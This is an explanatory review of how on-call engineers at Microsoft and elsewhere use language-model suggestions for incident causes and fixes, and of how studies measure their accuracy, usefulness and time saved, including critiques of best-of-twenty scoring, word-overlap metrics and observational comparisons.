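# Field evaluations of on-call engineers using language-model incident recommendations

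## How on-call engineers work and how a suggestion is judged

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of an online service that someone must respond to. Large operators keep an on-call engineer on duty at all hours to respond when a service raises an alert or a customer reports a failure. The engineer has to find out what broke and why, and repair it quickly. Since 2022, several operators, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon Web Services, have given on-call engineers help from language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to text. The model receives a description of the incident, sometimes with logs and measurements, and proposes a cause, a fix or both.

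How good the suggestions are depends on what engineers do during an incident and on what the researchers chose to count. An engineer may get nothing from a correct suggestion because she found the cause ten minutes earlier, but a wrong one can still help by sending her to the right part of the system.

### One incident, from report to recovery

Microsoft's researchers divide the life of an incident into detection, triage (routing the incident to a team), diagnosis and mitigation. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), in which Microsoft engineers graded suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, includes a real ticket. A customer wanted to attach a virtual machine (a simulated computer on the provider's hardware) running inside a private network to a workspace in a Microsoft product. Every attempt, through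 the product's interface or the command line, ended in the same connection timeout.

In this case the customer detected the incident. More often a monitor does, which is a program that tracks measurements from the service and raises an alert when one of them crosses a threshold. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a Microsoft monitor that fires when more than 4% of calls fail over sixty minutes. The engineers who own a service set up its monitors, so they decide in advance what will count as an incident. More sensitive settings produce more false alarms. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, compared with 13.7% in its other services.

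Next, on-call engineers decide which team gets the ticket. Chen and colleagues found that 90.7% of incidents caught by monitors went to the right team at the first attempt, partly because the monitor puts the failing service's name in the ticket's title. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the incidents that people reported. The customer's ticket was titled "Attach vm fails with connection timeout", which could plausibly be a problem for the virtual machine, network or workspace product team.

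The team that ends up with the ticket decides what to investigate and when to believe an explanation. In one incident, the customer's summary contained two clues. The workspace belonged to no virtual network, and the address in the error message resolved to a public one. The engineers recorded the root cause, meaning the fault or change that produced the incident, as a product limitation, because Microsoft did not support attaching a private machine directly to a public workspace. Nothing had broken, but a timeout looks much like a network fault, and an engineer could have spent a long time looking for one.

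Mitigation is the action that restores the service, whether or not anyone has repaired the root cause. The recorded mitigation in this case is a task to write better documentation, which did not restore the service or move the customer's machine. Records like this are common in tickets. A model that proposed a way to put the workspace on the customer's network might have helped the customer more, but its suggestion would have matched the recorded text poorly.

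One engineer can handle a small incident alone. For bigger ones, Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter on how the company manages outages, describes dividing authority among several people. An incident commander directs the response and assigns roles, an operations lead uses the tools that change the service, and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. The engineer who reads a model's suggestion therefore doesn't always have the authority to act on it.

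### A cause and a fix

A model can suggest a root-cause hypothesis ("the workspace is public and the machine is private") or a mitigation step ("undo this morning's configuration change"). An engineer can usually test a hypothesis by reading logs and running read-only queries, but carrying out a mitigation step means changing a running system, often while customers are waiting.

Engineers regularly mitigate an incident without fixing its root cause. In the severe generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, code bugs were the root cause of 21.5%, but a code change was the mitigation in only 7.6%. Engineers more often rolled back to an earlier version (15.2%) or improvised a fix for the symptom (22.4%), since writing, testing and releasing new code takes too long. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) defines a mitigation as any action that reduces the impact of a breakage,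 so engineers can mitigate an incident before they fix the bug. Google tells its responders to stop the impact first and look for the root cause afterwards, unless the cause is found early.

A rough idea of the cause may be enough to choose a mitigation. During one Google outage, customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters for six hours and forty minutes. By 9:56 a.m. the responders had traced the failure to a corrupt software image, but they didn't know where the bad copy came from. They began rebuilding the software to fetch the image from elsewhere, but errors stopped only at 12:11 p.m., after someone found and deleted the corrupt copy in Google's own storage. Google's reviewers concluded that rolling every image back to a known good state would have ended the outage by 10 a.m.

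A wrong hypothesis takes up an engineer's attention. One engineer interviewed by Ahmed and colleagues worried that an incorrect suggestion would make the investigation longer. In *Diviner*, a paper on an investigation tool at Meta, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that an engineer without an answer keeps investigating, while one with a plausible but unsupported answer may go in the wrong direction and delay the mitigation.

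A wrong suggestion can do more harm if people accept it. In May 2017 a developer at Google noticed that Google Home speakers were fetching voice-recognition data every thirty minutes instead of once a day, and he halted the software release responsible, which had reached 25% of users. A colleague linked the problem to a known bug. The team accepted the link, asked for a higher limit on traffic and resumed the release, but the known bug explained only some of the extra traffic. When the release reached every device, on a Saturday in June, users lost half their requests over the weekend. No language model was involved, but a fluent wrong diagnosis could do the same kind of harm by making the next step look safe.

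A wrong mitigation causes direct harm. During a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky load-shedding procedure (turning away part of the traffic to relieve the servers), which set off a cascading failure. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues concluded from this, in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, that the riskiness of a mitigation should match the severity of the outage.

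Engineers seem to judge diagnoses and fixes differently. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built an assistant that posts diagnoses into a company's incident channel. It named the right cause of all ten faults that the researchers planted. The six on-call engineers they interviewed trusted its diagnoses but doubted the fixes it recommended. The pilot is too small to show how large this gap is, but it is reason enough not to treat a success rate for causes as a success rate for fixes.

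### Why people still do most of the mitigation

The best count of who does what comes from Microsoft's own platform for serving language models. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, went through all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. Monitors or similar automatic checks caught 115 of them (74%) before any customer complained. The mitigation looked quite different:

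| What ended the incident | Incidents | How engineers applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Watching until the service recovered, no change made | 75 | by hand |
| Urgent change to code or configuration (hotfix) | 44 | by hand |
| Adding computing capacity | 15 | by hand |
| Restarting or rebalancing machines | 14 | partly automated |
| Moving traffic to a healthy endpoint or region | 7 | partly automated |
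| Deleting a bad deployment | 1 | by hand |

Engineers handled 135 of the 156 incidents (87%) by hand, but in 75 of those they only confirmed that there was nothing to do. Without those 75 cases, 60 of the remaining 81 incidents still needed a manual change.

The study's reported mitigation time of up to 49 hours is the 75th percentile for May, so about a quarter of that month's severe incidents took longer. The same percentile was 32 hours in April and 12 in June. The median stayed between six and eight hours throughout, so a typical severe incident took most of a working day. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a longer companion paper on the same incidents, measures mitigation time from the onset of the failure, so the hours include any time before somebody noticed.

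Engineers do this work by hand for fairly ordinary reasons. Someone has to write and test a hotfix, extra capacity depends on spare hardware, and a person still has to judge whether a failure has cleared up by itself. Ranganathan and colleagues add that many of the actions have a large effect and are risky to automate without clear rules for when to use them. Automation worked where engineers understood a failure well. After they built in a way to keep long requests alive, timeout errors for one customer fell from 2.72% of requests to 0.01% in three months.

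Language-model assistants were already in use on these incidents. Ranganathan and colleagues write in the longer paper that such tools improved triage and saved labour, but that most cases still needed a human decision. They do not quantify the improvement. Both papers leave out less severe incidents and cover one platform for three months, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere.

### What researchers measure

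Four terms come up in nearly every study of these tools, and they are easy to run together.

Accuracy is the share of suggestions that match the cause or mitigation engineers settled on after review, so it depends on how strictly a match is judged. Ghosh and colleagues count suggestions that identify the exact cause separately from those that give a useful direction, such as pointing to the right subsystem or ruling out another possible cause. For the customer with the virtual machine, "look at the network settings of the workspace" would have been a useful direction but not the exact cause.

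A usefulness rating is a score that an engineer gives a suggestion, and it can be high for one that was wrong but helpful. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that engineers adopted. It excludes incidents in which the tool showed nothing, so a cautious tool can have a high acceptance rate and help with very few incidents. Adoption also doesn't prove that a suggestion was correct, as the Google Home team found.

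Time saved is how much longer the incident would have lasted without the suggestion. Nobody can observe that, so every figure for time saved is an estimate. Studies also measure different durations. Time to mitigate runs from either the start of the failure or its detection until the service recovers. Time to resolve runs until the incident or its ticket is closed, which may be long after customers stop noticing a problem.

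### Where the evidence comes from

The simplest evidence comes from asking the incident owner, the engineer who diagnosed and resolved the incident, to rate the model's suggestions afterwards. Owners are the right people to ask, since even experts struggle to judge an incident they did not work on. But owners already know the answer and can fill in the rest of a vague suggestion, which may make it look perceptive. Ahmed and colleagues also found that some engineers could not clearly remember incidents from two months before. Ratings can show that a suggestion was relevant, but not how the engineer would have interpreted it while the cause was still unknown.

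A backtest runs the model on past incidents, using only the information available when each one began. It takes few resources, can cover thousands of incidents, and lets researchers compare models on identical cases, so it is the natural way to measure accuracy. The difficulty is keeping information learned later out of the model's input. Engineers often update a ticket's summary as they learn more, so Ahmed and colleagues used only the summary written when the ticket was created. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reviews engineers write afterwards mix what they knew during the incident with what they found out later. Some of the logs may also have expired by then, and some incidents never get a definite cause. Because no engineer takes part, a backtest cannot measure whether engineers accept the model's suggestions or how the suggestions affect the time spent on an incident.

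Feedback during live use fills part of that gap. Engineers press a button to approve or reject a suggestion, or the company records whether they adopted it. Approval or adoption is evidence that an engineer working under pressure read the suggestion and thought well of it. This feedback provides little information about engineers who ignored the suggestion, and an engineer who approves a diagnosis in the middle of an incident may find out the next day that it was wrong.

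Most companies estimate time saved observationally, by comparing mitigation times in incidents where engineers used the tool with those in incidents where they did not. Nobody assigned the tool at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Ghosh and colleagues found that median mitigation time at Meta varied more than tenfold across and within categories of cause. Some incidents end when an engineer undoes a change, and others need data repairs or a retrained model.

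Suppose a company has 200 incidents. Half take 30 minutes to mitigate and half take 300 minutes. Its new assistant has no effect, and engineers happen to use it on 80 of the easy incidents and 20 of the hard ones.

| | Time to mitigate | Incidents with the assistant | Incidents without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 minutes | 80 | 20 |
| Hard | 300 minutes | 20 | 80 |
| Average time | | 84 minutes | 246 minutes |

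The company can truthfully report that mitigation was 66% faster with the assistant, but the entire difference comes from selection. A milder tilt of 60 easy incidents and 40 hard ones still produces an apparent saving of 28%. If engineers instead turned to the assistant only when they were stuck, on 20 easy incidents and 80 hard ones, the same useless tool would appear to make mitigation take almost three times as long.

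Runbooks, which Microsoft calls troubleshooting guides, are written procedures for known kinds of incident. Chen and colleagues found that engineers mitigated incidents faster when a guide existed, and concluded that guides speed up the work. That may be true, but teams tend to write guides for failures they have met before, and those would probably have been mitigated faster even without a guide.

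Random assignment deals with the problem because it splits both easy and hard incidents roughly evenly between the groups. Without it, researchers can compare similar incidents. In the example, easy incidents take 30 minutes and hard ones take 300, with or without the assistant, so the saving disappears when the two kinds are compared separately. This method works only for differences that someone recorded, and records rarely include how hard an incident looked to the engineer who decided whether to open the assistant.

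## Microsoft, 2023: incident owners grade GPT-3 suggestions

Ahmed and colleagues ran the first large test of language models on real incident tickets. They gathered 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models on some of them and had the models propose causes and mitigations for others. Then they asked engineers who had resolved some of those incidents to score the proposals. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but people still cite the study's most favourable number in a form that the interviews don't support.

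### What the models had to work with

For each incident, the model received the ticket's title and the summary written when the ticket was opened. It got no logs or measurements and could not query the service. Ahmed and colleagues used only original summaries, which meant dropping many incidents, and they also removed images and tables. This makes the test harsh, since an on-call engineer opening the same ticket can see any screenshots in it.

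GPT-3 had not been trained on Microsoft's internal tickets, so the researchers fine-tuned it by continuing its training on past tickets paired with the recorded cause or mitigation. They did this with four OpenAI models. Curie has 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Codex has 12 billion, and Davinci and Code-davinci-002 each have 175 billion. Code-davinci-002 belongs to the GPT-3.5 generation. For comparison, they also trained RoBERTa and CodeBERT, two older models from outside the GPT family.

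Fine-tuning made the suggestions share much more wording with what engineers had recorded. According to Microsoft Research's blog post about the study, *Large-language models for automatic cloud incident management* (2023), it raised GPT-3.5's score on this overlap by 45.5% for causes and 131.3% for mitigations. Code-davinci-002's suggested mitigations were 9% to 23% closer to the recorded ones, depending on the measure, when a monitor rather than a person had detected the incident. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the regular patterns in incidents that monitors detect.

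The model's suggested mitigations improved by 26% when the researchers added the actual root cause to the input. This is unsurprising, but the figure comes from 166 test incidents, and in a live incident the engineer would have to find the cause first.

### Twenty-five interviews

For the human evaluation, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 incidents from the previous two months, each with a recorded cause and mitigation. They contacted all the owners, and 25 agreed to an interview of 20 to 30 minutes. The other owners might have scored the suggestions differently, since people who make time for an interview about a new tool may well be more curious about it than those who don't.

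Each owner reviewed one model's output at a time. For each of the four OpenAI models, the owner saw five possible root causes and a "none" option, picked the one most relevant to the incident, and scored it from 1 to 5 for correctness and for readability. The owner then did the same for mitigations. With RoBERTa and CodeBERT, the owner skipped the choice because each model produced only one suggestion.

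The label "correctness" is slightly misleading because the owners judged whether a suggestion was helpful and relevant compared with the actual cause or mitigation. A vague pointer to the right subsystem could therefore earn a decent score. In the previous section's terms, the score is closer to usefulness than to accuracy.

| Model | Root cause, mean | Root cause, median | Mitigation, mean | Mitigation, median |
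|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.56 | 1 | 1.60 | 1 |
| CodeBERT | 1.72 | 1 | 1.52 | 1 |
| Curie | 2.40 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 |
| Codex | 2.40 | 2 | 2.28 | 1 |
| Davinci | 2.88 | 3 | 3.04 | 3 |
| Code-davinci-002 | 2.56 | 2 | 3.16 | 3 |
| Best OpenAI score for each incident | 3.52 | 3 | 4.04 | 4 |

The OpenAI models scored between 2.28 and 3.16. None reached the middle of the scale for root causes, and only the two largest slightly exceeded it for mitigations. Codex's median of 1 for mitigations means at least 13 of the 25 owners gave the lowest possible score to the best of its five suggestions.

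Incident owners rated code-davinci-002's root causes 3.80 on average for readability but only 2.56 for correctness, and the other models had a similar gap. This is a problem during an incident because a wrong cause is harder to spot when it is clearly written.

Owners scored the two largest models higher for mitigations than for causes, but the on-call engineers Senja and colleagues interviewed trusted diagnoses more than fixes. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Microsoft's owners were grading fixes that nobody was about to run.

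### The best of twenty suggestions

The last row of the table has the highest scores, 3.52 for root causes and 4.04 for mitigations. Ahmed and colleagues took the highest score that any of the four OpenAI models received on each incident and averaged those. They present these averages as a sign of the models' overall strength. The averages do show that at least one model often produced something relevant, but they are much weaker evidence of what an engineer would get from a tool.

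These figures reflect two rounds of selection. The incident owner picked the best of five suggestions from each of four models, and the researchers then kept the highest of the four scores. A score of 3.52 or 4.04 therefore reflects the best of up to twenty suggestions, as judged by someone who already knew the answer. An on-call engineer given the same twenty would have no way to tell which one to believe.

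Selection of this kind raises scores even when every model is poor. Suppose four models each produce, at random, a worthless suggestion (score 1) three times out of four and a perfect one (score 5) otherwise. Each model averages 2.0. If someone who knows the answer keeps the best of the four suggestions for each incident, 68% of incidents will have a perfect suggestion and the average will rise to 3.7.

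The study's automatic scores show a similar jump. Code-davinci-002's first suggestion for a root cause scored 4.24 on BLEU-4, a measure of shared wording, and the best of its first five, meaning the one closest to the recorded answer, scored 7.15. In *CloudIR-Bench*, a public test of language models on incident reports, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) treat a best-of-five score as an upper bound that a reviewer can reach only by reliably spotting the best candidate.

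In a follow-up by Microsoft researchers, *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) generated one root cause per model instead of picking the best of five, and asked 18 owners to score them on 28 incidents. Their fine-tuned GPT-3 averaged 1.72 for correctness, compared with 2.40 to 2.88 for the fine-tuned GPT-3 models in the earlier interviews. The incidents and the training data also differed, so picking the best of five may explain only part of the gap. GPT-4, a much stronger model, received twenty similar past incidents along with each new one and averaged 2.47, no better than the older models had done with five attempts.

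### Nineteen out of twenty-seven

At the end of the interview, the owners also rated, from 1 to 5, how useful they thought language models were for resolving incidents. Ahmed and colleagues report that more than 70% gave a score of three or above, and this is the figure others tend to cite.

Two ratings were fives, nine were fours, eight were threes, six were twos and two were ones, so 19 of the 27 ratings, or 70.4%, were three or higher. However, only 25 owners took part. The averages in the correctness table are all exact multiples of one twenty-fifth, as expected with 25 people, so the two extra ratings appear only here, and Ahmed and colleagues don't explain them. If two ratings don't belong, the true share for 25 owners is between 68% and 76%, so the claim of "more than 70%" could be false.

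A bigger problem is the threshold of three, which is the midpoint of the scale. An owner who chose it may have meant "sometimes helpful" or "no strong view". Only 11 of the 27 ratings (41%) were a four or a five, and the average was 3.1. Zhang and colleagues defend the generous reading, arguing that a partly correct recommendation rated three out of five would help an engineer enormously, since nobody can describe a cause precisely when an incident has just begun. That may be right if the engineer recognises which part is correct, but it's less clear if the engineer follows the incorrect part.

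The sample is also small. If the 27 ratings came from a random draw of Microsoft's incident owners, the share giving three or above could plausibly be from about 52% to 84%. These owners volunteered, so they may not be representative.

Microsoft Research's blog post of May 2023 describes the result differently. It says that more than 70% of on-call engineers rated the usefulness of the recommendations three or better "in a real-time production setting". The phrase may mean only that the incidents came from production, which they did. But the owners gave their ratings in interviews after they had resolved the incidents, and the question was about language models in general. Ahmed and colleagues end their paper by naming deployment in production as the next step, so they were not describing a tool that engineers already used.

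ZenML's *LLMs for Cloud Incident Management and Root Cause Analysis*, an entry in a software vendor's collection of case studies, goes a little further and reports that the engineers rated the recommendations as useful "in production settings". It also infers that 30% of the recommendations may fall short of practical use, although the underlying figure is a share of engineers.

No engineer acted on any of these suggestions during an incident, so the study did not measure acceptance rate or time saved, and the 70% is not an estimate of either.

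### What the owners liked and what worried them

The owners' comments are in some ways more informative than their scores. One owner was very impressed that a model had found a root cause so hard to detect that the engineers had found it only in the review after the incident. The model had worked from a title and a short summary. If the engineers had seen and believed its suggestion at the start, it might have saved a lot of work. Another owner thought that even suggestions that weren't quite right could steer an engineer towards the real cause.

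One owner's major concern was that a wrong suggestion could prolong an investigation, but the interviews couldn't measure by how much.

One owner also questioned the models' input, pointing out that engineers don't record everything in the incident database and that some of the data is classified. Several owners complained that RoBERTa's and CodeBERT's suggestions were too generic to use.

Some also expected the models to struggle with rare incidents, which Ahmed and colleagues say are common at Microsoft. Zhang and colleagues later measured this by scoring how closely each new incident resembled its nearest match among earlier ones. About 19% had a very close match, about 11% had nothing similar, and the rest fell in between. A model that has learned from past tickets can help little with the 11%, which may be the incidents where engineers most want help.

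### Why shared wording was a poor guide

Ahmed and colleagues had thousands of test incidents but could interview only 25 people, so most of their comparisons rely on automatic scores. One of these, BLEU-4, calculates the share of a suggestion's single words that also occur in the recorded answer, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares.

In two of the paper's examples, the model's suggestion shared wording with the recorded mitigation but described a different action. In one incident, a customer's oversized messages had crashed a ledger (a shared record of transactions). The recorded mitigation was "A code upgrade with higher payload size solved the problem", and the model suggested "Republished the ledger with a higher payload size". In the other, a power loss had taken down database services. The recorded mitigation was "DB team mitigated the upstream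 issue in the West US region", and the model suggested "DB team mitigated the issue by restarting the service".

| Length of run | Ledger: runs shared with the record | Database: runs shared with the record |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 6 of 8 | 6 of 9 |
| Two words | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| Three words | 1 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Four words | 0 of 5 | 1 of 6 |

The ledger suggestion contains the essential step, the higher payload size. The database suggestion omits the upstream problem in the record and adds a restart that the record doesn't mention, but it scores higher because it begins with the same four words as the record. Plain BLEU-4 would give the ledger suggestion zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the record. Ahmed and colleagues used a smoothed version that avoids zeros, but the database suggestion still scores higher.

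Generic answers benefit most from BLEU-4 scoring. Across 1,780 test incidents, CodeBERT produced only two different mitigations, such as "issue is self-mitigated", but it scored 6.02 on BLEU-4, above Curie, Codex and Davinci, which all scored about 5.5. The incident owners gave its mitigations 1.52 for correctness, the lowest score in the study. For root causes, Davinci had the lowest BLEU-4 score of all six models, but the owners rated it highest.

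The automatic scores didn't track the owners' judgement. Ahmed and colleagues calculated correlations between three measures of shared wording and the owners' scores, and got values from −0.42 to +0.62, where +1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. In some comparisons, suggestions closer to the record tended to receive lower marks. With so few ratings, calculating many correlations can produce values around 0.4 in either direction by chance, and Ahmed and colleagues say they would need more cases to settle the matter.

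Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024) provided stronger evidence in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*. They tried three methods of using GPT-4 on Microsoft incidents, and two of the researchers checked a sample of the answers by hand. One method was an agent, a language model that runs searches or other tools in several steps before it answers.

| How GPT-4 worked | Correct causes | Answers with factual errors | Similarity in meaning to the record |
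|---|---|---|---|
| Ten similar past incidents in the input | 38 of 97 | 39 of 97 | 0.866 |
| The same, with an instruction to reason step by step | 38 of 97 | 12 of 97 | 0.865 |
| Agent that searched past incidents itself | 34 of 97 | 4 of 97 | 0.857 |

The last column uses BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling and so should be fairer to a paraphrase. The three methods score almost the same on it, although one made factual errors about ten times as often as another. The agent got slightly fewer causes right, but in 39 of its 63 failures it did not name a cause, which wastes little of an engineer's time.

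These measures still look unreliable with newer models. Tran and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on public incident reports from Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Atlassian. On the root causes of Azure incidents, GPT-5.2 scored 19.05 on METEOR, a word-matching measure that also gives credit for synonyms, while a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 19.75. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at diagnosis. Tran and colleagues warn that a suggestion can score well and still name the wrong cause.

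### How much a ticket can tell

Another possibility is that the title and summary contain too little information for a better model to use. When Roy and colleagues tried to write sample solutions for GPT-4 to imitate, they found it extremely hard to reason honestly from the title and description alone to the right cause. A model that gets the cause right from such a ticket is probably recognising a pattern from earlier incidents. That can be valuable, but it leaves the engineer with no evidence from the current incident to check.

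The owners' main recommendation in 2023 was to give the models the engineers' discussions as well. Roy and colleagues tried a version of this by attaching the discussion threads of past incidents to the examples that GPT-4 received, but found no clear gain. Many of the useful comments reported the result of a diagnostic step, which the model could not run on the new incident. Other comments were administrative, such as acknowledgements and status updates.

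Other researchers concluded that the model needs diagnostic data from the incident itself. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) said that *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps* had shown promise, but that a generic title and summary might miss the signals needed for a firm diagnosis. It introduced RCACopilot, which collects logs and other diagnostic data before a model predicts the category of the cause. An incident management team at Microsoft later used the system for several months.

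## Microsoft, 2023 to 2026: research tools used on live incidents

After the GPT-3 interviews, Microsoft's researchers began giving engineers their tools to use during real incidents. RCACopilot gathers diagnostic data and suggests a category of cause. Xpert suggests a query to run on the service's logs, and ActionNex suggests the next step to the people who manage large outages. Most of the accuracy figures for these tools come from past incidents. There is much less evidence from live use, mainly one month's data on Xpert and general statements that engineers liked the other two.

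### RCACopilot, from an alert to a suggested cause

RCACopilot starts when a monitor raises an alert. Each type of alert has its own handler, a workflow that engineers build by hand in a web application. The handler works like a decision tree, with the result of each step determining the next. Some steps widen or narrow the search, for example from a large group of mail servers to a single machine. Others run a query or a script, or suggest a mitigation such as restarting the service.

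The handler for email stuck in a delivery queue first checks whether the alert matches a known issue. If it does, the handler immediately shows the engineer the mitigation, without using a language model. Otherwise it runs a script that looks for parts of the program blocking one another, and its next step depends on the most common error message. Engineers previously did this kind of work by following troubleshooting guides, which could be vague or out of date. One guide listed checking a log as a step but gave no instructions for doing it.

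*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* gives an example of why the extra data matter. A monitor reported that a mail server could not connect to the server that passes on outgoing mail, but the alert did not include the cause. RCACopilot collected error logs, which showed that the machine could not look up network names. It also counted the open network sockets (the connection points that programs use to exchange data), which an engineer with only the alert would have had little reason to do. A single mail program held 14,923 of the 15,276 sockets, and the machine had run out of ports.

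After the handler finishes, the language model condenses the collected data, which can exceed 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), into a summary of 120 to 140 words. A much smaller program then finds five similar past incidents, each with a different category of cause. The language model picks the one most likely to share the new incident's cause, or answers that the incident is unlike any of them. Experienced on-call engineers review the result, which is a short label such as "HubPortExhaustion" and a paragraph explaining the choice.

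The search for similar incidents strongly favours recent ones:

similarity = 1 / (1 + distance) × e^(−0.3 × days apart)

Distance measures how much the two incidents' diagnostic data differ. A past incident keeps 74% of its score after one day, 12% after a week and almost none after 20 days. The developers chose this weighting because 93.8% of recurring incidents in their data came back within 20 days. The tool therefore depends on engineers having diagnosed and labelled last week's incidents before the next one arrives.

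### How good the suggested causes were

The developers tested RCACopilot on 653 incidents that occurred over one year in Transport, the Microsoft service that delivers around 150 billion emails a day. They gave the tool three quarters of the incidents as history and tested it on the remaining quarter, about 163. Transport's engineers had labelled the cause of every incident by hand.

With GPT-4, RCACopilot reached a micro-F1 score of 0.766. Micro-F1 counts every incident equally and, when a tool gives each incident one label, equals the share of correct labels, so RCACopilot got about 125 of the 163 right. Its macro-F1 score, which gives every category of cause the same weight, was only 0.533, so it was much better at common causes than at rare ones. This weakness matters because about a quarter of the year's incidents had a cause that Transport's engineers had not seen before.

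In one of those new cases, a full disk had crashed many processes. RCACopilot generated a new label, "I/O Bottleneck", meaning a problem with reading or writing data, and the engineers later labelled the incident "DiskFull". The developers count this as a close match. The label would have pointed an engineer to the right area, but she would still have had to find out that the disk was full.

Most of the accuracy came from the data that the handlers collected:

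| What GPT-4 received about the new incident | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The alert only | 0.379 |
| The collected diagnostic data | 0.689 |
| A summary of the diagnostic data | 0.766 |
| The alert and the diagnostic data together | 0.525 |

The first row supports the earlier suspicion that a ticket contains too little information for a diagnosis. The last row is more surprising, because adding the alert to the diagnostic data made the predictions worse. The developers think too much information confuses the model.

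GPT-4 scored only 0.026 when given the summary but no past incidents. The score is probably a poor measure of its ability to diagnose, because without examples it had no way to know which labels Microsoft's engineers use.

All these results come from one service, and the developers recommend testing the tool on others. RCACopilot also needs a monitor to detect the problem and a handler for that type of alert. It would not help with an incident that a customer reports first, like the virtual machine that could not join its workspace.

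### What engineers said about RCACopilot

Microsoft has used the data collection part of RCACopilot for over four years. More than 30 teams use it, and the ten heaviest users had 735 handlers switched on, with two teams accounting for 417 of them. The part that uses a language model to predict causes is much newer. When its developers published their results, only the Transport team had used it, for several months.

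The language model takes about four seconds to make a prediction, but the handlers take between 15 seconds and 14 minutes on average, depending on the team. With the slowest handlers, an engineer may well form her own view before the suggestion arrives.

The developers collected feedback through the emails that notify engineers of an incident. They report that most engineers were satisfied, but not how many replied or what they were asked. They also say the tool saves significant time on collecting data, routing incidents, mitigation and post-incident reviews, but give no figure.

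None of this feedback distinguishes the data collection from the predictions. The only specific praise is that engineers found handlers convenient to build because they could reuse steps from existing ones. Since 30 teams had the data collection and only one had the predictions, most of the praise is probably for the data collection. The developers don't give an accuracy or acceptance rate for the predictions in live use, and the 0.766 was measured on past incidents.

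An engineer had to approve any change to the service. She reviewed the predicted category and could carry out or ignore the mitigation steps suggested in a handler.

### Xpert and the query an engineer would have written

During an incident, engineers at Microsoft write KQL queries to search logs and measurements. They have to choose the right database, table and columns, and a small mistake can produce a misleading result. In *Xpert*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined 346,508 incident tickets that contained such queries and found that more than half had only one, so they designed Xpert to suggest the first query as soon as a ticket comes in.

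Xpert finds similar past incidents in the same service and gives GPT-4 their descriptions and the queries that engineers used. GPT-4 writes a query for the new incident, and a program checks whether it follows the rules of the query language. If it doesn't, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again, which repaired 91 of 161 invalid queries in a backtest. Jiang and colleagues also limited how long Xpert waits for information, so that in at least 95% of incidents its suggestion would be ready before the engineer posted a query.

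The engineer decides whether to run the suggested query. The query only reads data, but a bad one can still waste time or mislead. In one example, GPT-4's query closely resembled the engineer's and scored 87 out of 100 on METEOR, the word-matching measure used in the successors to the GPT-3 study. However, it reversed several conditions, used the wrong table and would not have run.

Jiang and colleagues then ran Xpert in one service for about a month. They compared it with CodeT5+, a smaller model that they retrained every week, and with a version of Xpert that could not learn from new incidents.

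| Tool | Suggested queries identical to the engineer's |
|---|---|
| CodeT5+, retrained weekly | 2.6% |
| Xpert without new incidents | 11.1% |
| Xpert with new incidents added once engineers had posted their own queries | 17.7% |

The gain from new incidents makes sense, because in an average month more than 60% of queries followed a pattern that engineers had not used in earlier months. In the backtest on 3,000 incidents from ten services, 29.2% of Xpert's queries were identical to the engineers'. The live figure is lower, but it comes from a single service, which may be harder than those ten.

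An exact match is a strict test, since a query can differ from the engineer's and be just as useful. But it can also be lenient, because the engineers could see Xpert's suggestion before they wrote anything, and Jiang and colleagues say the engineers based the recorded queries on the recommendations. An engineer who pasted in Xpert's query would produce an exact match even if a better query existed. The 17.7% therefore includes both cases where Xpert predicted what the engineer wanted and cases where the engineer adopted its suggestion.

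Jiang and colleagues report no other evidence about users from the pilot, such as a survey, a count of how many suggestions engineers ran or an estimate of time saved. But they report that Xpert responded in about five seconds, which is fast enough for an incident.

### GPT-4 with similar past incidents

The GPT-4 study by Zhang and colleagues is included here because it uses the same technique as Xpert, but engineers never used the system on a live incident. GPT-4 received each test incident with 20 similar ones, all drawn from 101,308 Microsoft incidents from January 2021 to September 2022. The incidents' owners scored the diagnoses after the incidents were over, so nobody had to approve an action.

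Giving GPT-4 similar incidents as examples raised its scores across six automatic measures by about 50% over giving it no examples, while 20 randomly chosen incidents raised them by only about 6%. GPT-4 evidently needed the content of the matching incidents much more than a demonstration of the task. Including about 160 incidents lowered the scores by around 10%, probably because most of them were irrelevant.

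In one case from the study, a technician could not reseat a network cable because the repair system had the wrong data about the equipment. GPT-4 gave the right cause in almost the same words as the record of an earlier incident with nearly the same title. The answer came from that record, so GPT-4 would presumably have given it even if the cause had been different this time.

The incident owners' average score for correctness was 2.47 out of 5. Most of the lowest-scoring incidents were side effects of a failure in another service, and one owner thought they shouldn't count as normal cases. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 2.95 without them.

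The researchers appear to have removed eight of 32 ratings. The published averages all fit 32 ratings, although the study describes 28 incidents, and the percentages for the remaining cases fit 24. If so, all eight removed ratings must have been 1s, the lowest possible score, because the total falls by only about eight points. Eleven of the 32 ratings would then have been 1s. Excluding side effects may be fair to the model, but an on-call engineer reading a new ticket usually doesn't know yet that another service is to blame.

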